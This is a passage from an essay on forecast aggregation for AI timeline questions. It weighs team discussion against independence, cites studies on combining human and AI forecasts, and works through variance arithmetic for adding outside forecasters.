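Stopping forecasters from talking to one another would make their forecasts more independent, but evidence from geopolitical forecasting suggests it would also make them less accurate. In a tournament that began in 2011 and was funded by a US intelligence research agency, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to work in teams. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the teams were more accurate.

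In the coin example, two people who saw different flips both say 2/3, and so does their average. If they tell each other what they saw, both say 4/5, which is the right answer. Their forecasts are now perfectly correlated, but the average has improved, and nobody has to guess how far to extremize it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted in *Collective Wisdom* (2011), similarly argues that if crowds succeeded only by averaging independent guesses, scientists would make faster progress by not reading each other's papers.

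But the two people have to exchange evidence. If they say only "two-thirds", neither can tell whether the other saw a different flip. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, a problem Tausczik and Boons call shared information bias (*Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*). A team of AI forecasters could spend an hour on the latest METR graph and never hear from the one member who has managed a large software project with AI agents. Collecting written reasons before the meeting would make that less likely.

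Alur and colleagues tested ways to combine forecasts from several runs of an AI system. A language model that read all the forecasts and chose a final probability was less accurate than the plain mean because it gave outliers too much influence. They got better results when the model identified where the forecasts disagreed and searched for facts that could settle the disagreement. A human moderator could do the same, at least for disputes about facts.

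The tournament's questions were also easier to learn from than questions about AI timelines. They typically resolved within months, so team members could find out whose arguments had led to accurate forecasts. A team that discusses HLMI may become more confident without ever finding out whether it has become more accurate.

### Recruiting from outside the network

A discussion can't supply evidence that nobody in the group has, so organisers may want to recruit people who read different sources and have different colleagues. These newcomers may be less accurate and still help. Suppose ten colleagues each have an error variance of 100 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their mean has an error variance of 55. An outsider joins whose errors are independent of theirs but typically twice as large, which is a variance of 400. With equal weights, the variance of the mean becomes

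(10² × 55 + 400) / 11² = 48.8.

The group would gain even if the outsider's typical error were three times that of a colleague.

Ten such outsiders from a single network could make the forecast worse. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their mean has a variance of 220. Weighting all twenty people equally gives a variance of 68.75, compared with 55 for the original ten. The outsiders would still help if they had 20% of the total weight instead of half, since the variance would then be 44. Ten outsiders from ten different networks would help much more. If their errors were independent, weighting all twenty people equally would reduce the variance to 23.75.

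The effect of adding poorer forecasters depends on how many join and whether they share errors. Wang and colleagues describe a selection method by Lichtendahl and Winkler that first drops models that do worse than a simple benchmark, then excludes pairs whose errors are too highly correlated. Organisers could use it for short-term AI questions, but not for HLMI, where nobody has a record of accuracy. If they instead turned away newcomers whose dates seemed unreasonable, they would tend to select people who already agreed with the group.
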